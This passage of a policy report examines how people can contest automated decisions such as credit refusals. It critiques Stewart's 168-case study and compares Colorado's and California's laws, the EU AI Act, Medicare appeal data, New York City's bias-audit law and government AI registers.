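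Precise rules can also produce bad decisions quickly. Copyright rules protect a platform from liability if it removes material whenever someone complains, so it has little reason to examine the complaint. If credit bureaus had to delete every disputed entry within days, people with real debts would dispute all of them.

### Five points of failure

A person may have the right to contest a decision but be unable to use it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) identifies five points where a challenge can fail. It argues that research and regulation have concentrated on one of them, the lack of a reason for the decision, and neglected the other four.

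| Missing | How it would affect Pereira | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Tolland says only that it cannot lend to her | A statement of reasons |
| Evidence | She reads "payment history" but cannot see the entry or check what it did to her score | Access to her file, to similar cases or to a test of the system |
| Forum | She can prove that she paid, but nobody at the bank hears complaints about refusals | A route of appeal |
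| Standards | A manager hears her, but the bank has never said what would justify changing a decision | Published criteria |
| Remedy | Fenwick admits the mistake and leaves the entry in her file | A duty to correct the record and decide again |

Pereira's letter was unusually specific, so she has a reason for the refusal, and her bank statement is good evidence that the entry is false. But she can't show that the error caused the refusal, because only Fenwick can recalculate her score. For an applicant who scored 540, correcting the same 40-point error would have raised the score to 580, which is still too low for approval.

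Stewart presents the five as stages in a sequence, in which a failure at any stage blocks the challenge. But how much evidence a person needs depends on who has to prove what. Many people won against Robodebt at the tribunal without access to the system, because the department had to prove the debt. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation can partly make up for a person's lack of evidence.

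### Stewart's study of 168 cases

Stewart also collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including employment, housing, credit and criminal justice. For each case, he recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Challengers with full access had the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Those with partial access had the outputs or could infer patterns from group data. He counted a case as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least US$50,000, a judgment or injunction for the challengers, or a regulator's finding against the organisation.

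| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases (93 per cent), while those without it won one of 11. In that one case, California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

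The quality of the explanation made little difference. Challengers with access to the evidence won between 92 and 94 per cent of the time, however good the explanation was. In four cases, the challenger received a detailed explanation but had no access to the evidence, and all four challenges failed.

Stewart says selection almost certainly explains much of this pattern, and he does not claim that access causes success. Lawyers decline cases they can't prove, challengers may drop a case when the evidence turns out to be weak, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong. Government agencies, which can demand documents, had access in every resolved case they brought. Some successes, such as federal action against a company that falsely advertised a "robot lawyer", have little to do with an individual challenging a decision.

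The way Stewart coded the cases may have strengthened the pattern. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. A specific claim is more likely to win, so his measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. Stewart also coded every case himself. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, his coding of access matched in 47, but this doesn't show whether anyone else would have agreed.

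His tables are also inconsistent. The main results show 10 failures without access, the table on explanations shows 12, and the list of cases contains 13. Three cases probably explain most of the difference. He writes that challenges to Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn failed despite access to evidence, but his list records all three as having no access. With 13 failures, the success rate without access would be one in 14, so the gap remains, but it depends on a few cases that he classified inconsistently.

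At least one entry is wrong. The list records *People v. Wakefield* as a success with full access, but Wakefield lost without seeing the source code. Correcting this would slightly strengthen the pattern.

A more serious problem is that Stewart uses six lawsuits against internet platforms to show that full access is not enough when the law gives a company immunity, but the challengers probably didn't have full access. Courts dismissed the lawsuits before the two sides would normally exchange evidence. The legal point is still correct, since nobody can win a claim that the law doesn't recognise, but these cases don't test what evidence can achieve.

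The study offers almost no comparison for loan applicants, because every resolved credit case in the list involved some access. Stewart argues that a case should fail because the evidence doesn't support it, not because the person couldn't get the evidence. This argument depends less on the study's numbers and seems right whatever the true success rates are.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation", a right to submit altered versions of one's own application and see the results. After an adverse decision, the applicant would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. The applicant could make up to 50 queries, each returning a score, a confidence interval and a percentile ranking, but would not see the system's code or training data. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the original decision, and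 if it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the applicant's favour.

Any of the following results would give grounds for an appeal:

- The change turns a refusal into an acceptance, or the reverse.
- It moves the applicant's ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves the ranking by more than five points when the applicant is within ten points of the threshold.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

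In Stewart's invented example, an employer's software gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference. If it could say only that it had trained the model on past data and did not know why the scores differed, she would win.

The method works best for changes that shouldn't matter, such as a name or the format of a date. Pereira's disputed entry is a missed payment, which any sensible credit model would count against her. Deleting it would raise her score to 620. The test would show that she was refused the loan because of the entry, but she would still need her bank statement to show that the entry was false. Together they would be strong evidence, and she could have them within days.

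Deciding which changes count as equivalent is harder. "25 years' experience" and "extensive experience" might mean the same thing for one job but not for another. Stewart leaves this judgment to whoever hears the appeal, and regulators would draw up standard sets of tests for each field.

The thresholds could also produce too many appeals. Stewart estimates that about 8 per cent of altered inputs would move a ranking by 20 points or more, though he gives no data for this. If an applicant runs 12 standard tests and each has an independent 8 per cent chance of moving the ranking that far, the probability that at least one does is 63 per cent (1 − 0.92¹²). More applicants would meet his 15-point threshold. Some of these results would expose real defects, but if most refused applicants had grounds for appeal, the people hearing the appeals would probably start to approve or reject them in bulk.

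### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies would object that applicants could learn to trick the system, or that competitors could copy it. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1 per cent of a typical model's possible inputs. He adds that US civil rights groups have tested landlords since 1968 by sending pairs of similar applicants who differ in a characteristic such as race, and that this has not led to the gaming that critics might have predicted.

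The reply is convincing for complicated models but not for a simple credit score. Suppose Marsh's model adds up points for 12 factors, each divided into five bands. Pereira could submit her own file once and then change each factor to its four other bands, one at a time. That takes 49 queries (1 + 12 × 4). The differences between the scores would give her the entire points table, which she could sell to a rival of Marsh's.

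Fenwick could make copying harder by returning only "approve" or "refuse", although Pereira wouldn't learn how close she came. It could also publish the table. People who saw it would mostly respond by paying their bills on time and borrowing less, because they can't easily fake what their phone company reports. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where the people being tested may want to commit fraud. Stewart would let only licensed representatives or regulators run the tests in those cases.

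An organisation could also cheat by programming its system to behave better when it recognises a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently. He also accepts that many applicants would need professional help to think of useful tests, and proposes automatic tests that give results in plain language.

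### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as inadequate. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and years of litigation followed over whether its answer was good enough.

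The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It linked the explanation to the right to contest, since people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand.

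If a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law cannot replace this weighing with a general rule that exempts trade secrets. Someone independent therefore sees the information even if the applicant does not, which makes this approach better than the one in *Loomis*, where the defendant had to accept the secrecy of the formula.

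Under this ruling, Fenwick could tell Pereira that her score would have been 620 without the missed payment, which is close to what she needs. But Fenwick would choose which changes to report, whereas Stewart's proposal would let Pereira choose which changes to test, including ones Fenwick did not want to mention. The ruling also concerns the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, so it helps her only if Tolland draws strongly on the score, as in SCHUFA.

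### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took part. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III, including credit-scoring systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and EU or national law can restrict it.

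This would give Pereira an explanation even if Lund had read her file carefully before refusing. However, Article 86 contains no right to reconsideration, appeal or a remedy. It may also be hard to apply when a bureau and a bank share the work. The Commission's draft guidelines treat the bureau as a deployer of the scoring system, but Tolland decides to refuse. Each company could refer Pereira to the other, unless a court extends the reasoning in SCHUFA to the AI Act. The article will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply.

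### Colorado's new law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines several of these rights. It covers decisions about lending, housing, jobs, education, insurance, health care and essential government services, but does not list policing or sentencing. It applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking someone. So it would cover Pereira's refusal whether or not Lund read her file.

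If Tolland were in Colorado, it would have to do the following:

- Before using the system, it must tell applicants that it does so, which it can do with a prominent public notice.
- Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the sources of the data.
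- On request, it must tell the person how to correct inaccurate personal data.
- On request, it must offer meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- It must keep the records needed to show that it complied for at least three years.

The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. This helps Pereira because her bank statement is primary evidence. She could also have the missed-payment entry corrected. The law does not require anyone to correct a score or a prediction, but Fenwick's score would presumably rise once the entry was gone.

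Enforcement is the law's weakest part. The law doesn't define "commercially reasonable", and a bank could argue that reviewing thousands of small loans would cost too much. Pereira could not sue under the new law if Tolland refused to review her case, because only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. For the first financial year, the legislature gave the department US$46,190 for this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. An office with that budget can pursue a few serious cases, but it can't hear appeals from individual applicants.

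The law replaces one that Colorado passed in 2024 and never put into effect. According to Davis Polk, the new version drops mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. The 2024 act would also have required a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, while the new one requires a description of the decision and the system's role. Lenders must still give reasons under federal law, so this change matters more to tenants and job applicants than to borrowers. The new law adds a rule voiding contract terms that shift a developer's or deployer's liability for its own unlawful discrimination onto the other. This partly addresses Nissenbaum's complaint about ownership without liability.

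#### The draft rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The office published a first draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. At the time of the hearing, the rules were still an interim draft dated 6 October.

Business groups wanted more time and narrower coverage. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between publication and compliance. The attorney general's office had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. A lenders' association, AFSA (2026), wanted narrower coverage of credit decisions in which software merely applies a rule that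 staff once applied by hand. If the rules were narrowed in this way, Tolland might argue, depending on the wording, that its cut-off of 600 is such a rule, as it could in Britain. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

The law also faced a court challenge from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the pending case could delay the law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the law's effective date.

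### California's rules

California's regulations on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy law, take effect on the same day. Both states require advance notice (Morrison Foerster, 2026), but Colorado's other rights begin only after an adverse outcome. In California, people can ask how a system works and can often opt out before it decides anything. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

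California's threshold is higher because its rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A lender whose officers really analyse each file would be outside them. Zweifel-Keegan adds that many systems may not be covered because the underlying privacy law applies only to certain businesses. That law also exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already govern. Pereira would therefore probably gain more from Colorado's law, even though an opt-out sounds like a stronger right.

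### How many people appeal

The best recent figures on how people use appeal rights come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are privately run versions of Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

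The traditional Medicare programme, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. Its latest comparable figures are for 2022, when people appealed 6.4 per cent of refusals and won 28.7 per cent of the appeals. Per 1,000 refusals, the two programmes compare as follows:

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Not appealed | 885 | 936 |
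| Appealed and upheld | 22 | 46 |
| Appealed and reversed | 93 | 18 |

In the Medicare Advantage figures, 93 of every 1,000 refusals were reversed on appeal and 885 were never appealed. If everyone had appealed, the total number of reversals would have been between 93, if none of the additional appeals had succeeded, and 978, if all of them had. The figures therefore don't establish that about 807 of every 1,000 refusals were wrong. If the additional appeals had succeeded half as often as the actual ones, there would have been about 450 reversals. Doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which suggests a lower success rate for the rest. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or not know that they can.

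A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. The figures don't separate refusals that software influenced from those that staff made alone, so they show how people use appeals but don't measure the accuracy of algorithms.

Still, 93 reversals per 1,000 refusals is a lot, and appeals succeed more often for some treatments. According to the American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, a federal inspector general found that insurers reversed 95 per cent of appealed refusals to approve admission to skilled nursing facilities. An insurer that loses 19 of every 20 appeals about one service should re-examine its refusals that were not appealed.

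KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 2025 and includes Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Because the Medicare Advantage figure covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests, it does not necessarily mean that success rates fell after 2024. Insurers did not have to publish how many people appealed, so nobody can calculate from these figures how many of every 1,000 Medicaid refusals were reversed.

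Figures for credit are less reliable. Stewart says that Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, or one for every 25 people who use credit, but he gives no source. By contrast, about a quarter of participants in the Federal Trade Commission's 2013 study disputed an error when they had a researcher's help. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that many people with errors in their files never dispute them. Appeals were rarer still in Robodebt, where Carney estimated that one decision in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

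Making part of the review automatic can reduce the dependence on individual complaints. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid plans and the marketplace have no such step, and KFF notes that the inspector general has suggested this may explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more refusals at the first stage. The explanation is plausible, but the programmes also differ in other ways. A bank could try something similar for borderline refusals. If Tolland sent each refused applicant within 25 points of the cut-off the entries that had lowered their score, and automatically reconsidered anyone who disputed one, Pereira would only have to reply that she had paid the bill.

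## Published audits and public registers

Joan Pereira's complaint can show that Fenwick's file on her was wrong, but not how many other files are wrong. An outside audit is an examination of a system by someone independent of the organisations that built or use it. A public register lists and describes the systems that an organisation or government uses.

Suppose Fenwick's files contain a harmful error for 5 per cent of people who moved house in the past year and for 1 per cent of everyone else. Each person who complains will look like an unlucky exception, and Fenwick can correct each file without asking what went wrong. An auditor who checks 1,000 files from each group, whether or not the people in them complained, should find about 50 errors among recent movers and ten among everyone else. She can then investigate why moving house makes errors more likely.

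Public registers mainly help outsiders find out that a system exists, since people cannot demand an audit of a system they don't know about. Registers provide less information about how well a system works.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The best test of compulsory published audits comes from hiring. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

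The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 20 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and continue to use the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

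The auditor must calculate ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. In the city's worked example, the ratio is 0.98 for women overall but 0.79 for Native American women, because the tool selected seven of the 17 who applied. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90, so figures for small groups can change a lot by chance.

The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Employers must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but they need not offer another form of assessment. The maximum fine is US$1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

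### What the ratio can miss

Many tools score candidates without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, meaning the two groups have equal rates. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, it has selected 16 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women. The employer can still publish the ratio of 1.00, although the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

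The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts, and this would matter if a legislature extended the method to lending. A bank that approves 95 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women has an impact ratio of 0.95, yet it refuses women twice as often as men. The ratio doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.00.

The rules also leave auditors largely to decide for themselves how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

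### The search of 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices that the law requires. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers they examined had published an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit and 12 a notice.

The other 95 per cent may have been acting legally, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same ranking software. One gives the ranking half the weight and each of two interviews a quarter, so it needs an audit, while the other gives the ranking and a single interview equal weight, so it doesn't. Employers judge for themselves whether the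 law covers their tools, and they don't have to publish their weights.

An employer with no published audit may have no automated decision tool, may have one that the law doesn't cover, or may be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* uses its title phrase for cases where an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

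Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors in a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024) said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it could become evidence in a federal discrimination case. *Null Compliance* puts the city's maximum fine at US$547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

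The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to candidates. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, mostly for professional work, so the rates may differ elsewhere. The ambiguity about silence doesn't depend on the sample, because it comes from the wording of the rules.

### Enforcement and what has changed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the city's AI hiring law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem when it examined the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least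 17 potential violations among the same companies. Because these companies had published audits, they were probably among the more conscientious.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two during the review period (Hoodline, 2026). So few complaints are weak evidence that employers were complying, because three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it was about. Mayuga (2025), then DCWP's commissioner, had told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her agency was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

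DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but it declined to look for violations that nobody had reported. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no power to look for them, while the Comptroller concluded that it does. The Comptroller seems right, because the law's enforcement clause does not require a complaint first.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) separately orders a study of how algorithmic decision tools affect employees. DCWP may now read published audits more closely, but employers still decide for themselves whether the audit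 law covers them.

### Government registers in Britain, Canada and the United States

Registers of government systems avoid part of this problem, because a government can order its own departments to list what they use. But the three best-known schemes still depend heavily on what departments choose to report.

| | UK transparency records | Canadian impact assessments | US federal inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
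| Entries | 136 records | About 18 in April 2024 | 3,611 uses for 2025 |
| Total to compare them with | Departments' own lists | 303 tools in a university's register | No independent total |
| Main exemptions | Details that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests; police forces need not take part | National security systems; provincial and city police | Defense Department and intelligence agencies |
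| Who checks accuracy | Mainly the department itself | The department, with peer review above the lowest risk level | The agency itself, with occasional outside audits |

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies explain what a tool does and why they use it. It became compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives the current figure as 136 records from 73 bodies.

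According to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, departments met a target to publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. But the target relied on departments to identify their own tools, and it excluded the public bodies attached to those departments. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets organisations withhold information that could prejudice law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people to game a system. It only encourages bodies outside central government, such as police forces, to publish records.

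Before a Canadian federal department automates all or part of a decision about a person, it completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire that produces a risk score. The score places the system in one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. At the top two levels, which begin above 50 per cent of the maximum score, a person must make the final decision. A department that reports enough safeguards gets a 15 per cent reduction in its score, so a system that scores 58 per cent can drop to about 49, into the second level, where decisions may be fully automated. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has an incentive to describe its safeguards generously.

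Departments must publish these assessments, but they had published only about 18 by April 2024. Researchers at Western University in Ontario had by then found 303 automated tools in the federal government. The gap overstates non-compliance, since many tools made no decisions about individuals and the rule does not apply to older systems that departments have left unchanged. Canada launched a separate register in late 2025, listing more than 400 systems.

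The American inventory is the largest. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's total. Part of the growth probably comes from better reporting. NASA's total rose to 425, an increase of about 2,260 per cent according to FedScoop. That increase accounts for more than a fifth of the government-wide rise. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies need only certify their use of common commercial products, but they must list every high-impact use individually. Civilian law enforcement has no general exemption, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes immigration enforcement, publishes an inventory.

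Agencies must offer people an appeal when they use AI for high-impact purposes, unless the agency's chief AI officer waives the requirement. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact uses and finds an appeal process recorded for only 16. Most of the entries on safeguards are blank. A blank doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing, and agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. But even if an appeal process exists, someone who has lost a benefit can't use it if she can't find it. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, checked an earlier round of inventories at 23 agencies and told 15 of them to correct or complete theirs.

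### The AI Act's database and impact assessments

The EU's AI Act will create a register that also covers private companies. Developers of most systems on the Annex III list will have to enter them in a public EU database before selling them or putting them into service. Public authorities will also have to register their use of these systems, but private organisations will not. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section that only the Commission and national authorities can read.

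A developer can decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but the 2024 act requires the developer to register that decision too. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty, and EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) reports that a weaker version survived the 2026 amendments. The duty is worth keeping because it partly solves New York's problem. If employers there had to register their view that the law doesn't cover them, DCWP would know whom to question.

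Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the results to a regulator. Public authorities also publish a summary in the database, but a company in Fenwick's position does not, so Pereira could not read its assessment there. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists "greater allowances" for these assessments among the 2026 changes. The assessments are due to begin in December 2027, like the act's other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems.

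### Does publicity discipline deployers?

The argument for publishing audits and registers is that an organisation will behave better if it expects outsiders to see what it does. This works only if someone reads the record and is able to judge it and act on it.

Published audits and transparency statements are often hard to find. Cornell students who searched for bias audits clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average without finding what they wanted, and only 31 per cent of the documents they thought were bias audits actually were. Australia has required most federal agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many of the statements were hard to find or uninformative.

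Readers who find an audit may not be able to judge it. None of the New York reports gave job seekers enough explanation to decide whether to apply, and employers don't have to say that a lower ratio is worse. A candidate who understands that 0.85 is a moderately good result still doesn't know whether the employer's human recruiters would score 0.95 or 0.70. *Working in the open*, from Britain's Government Digital Service, describes an analysis of published records to find out how much they improve public understanding and trust, but answering that question also requires asking the public.

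The power to act is probably the hardest condition to meet. A job seeker who dislikes an employer's ratio can refuse to apply, but that may hurt her more than the employer. She could bring a discrimination claim, but federal support for claims based on unequal results is shrinking. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking this part of the law. Newspapers and the Ombudsman had publicly described Robodebt's income averaging by 2017, yet the government kept using it until the 2019 court challenge.

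A requirement to publish audits can still have some effect before anyone reads them. One employer told the Cornell team that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City because of the law. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law's greatest benefit may be to make employers measure what their tools do. That seems plausible, although an employer that drops its software may go back to recruiters whose bias nobody measures.

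The more promising reforms rely on professional readers. *Null Compliance* recommends a central collection of audits in a standard format, and a law that covers every tool that scores applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. Legislators could also change who picks the auditor. In an experiment with pollution audits in India, Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. For credit files, a regulator could assign an auditor to Fenwick, publish the error rates for each group and order the bureau to correct the cause of the errors. If the published error rate for people who had recently moved were 5 per cent, Tolland would find it harder to dismiss a complaint like Pereira's as improbable.
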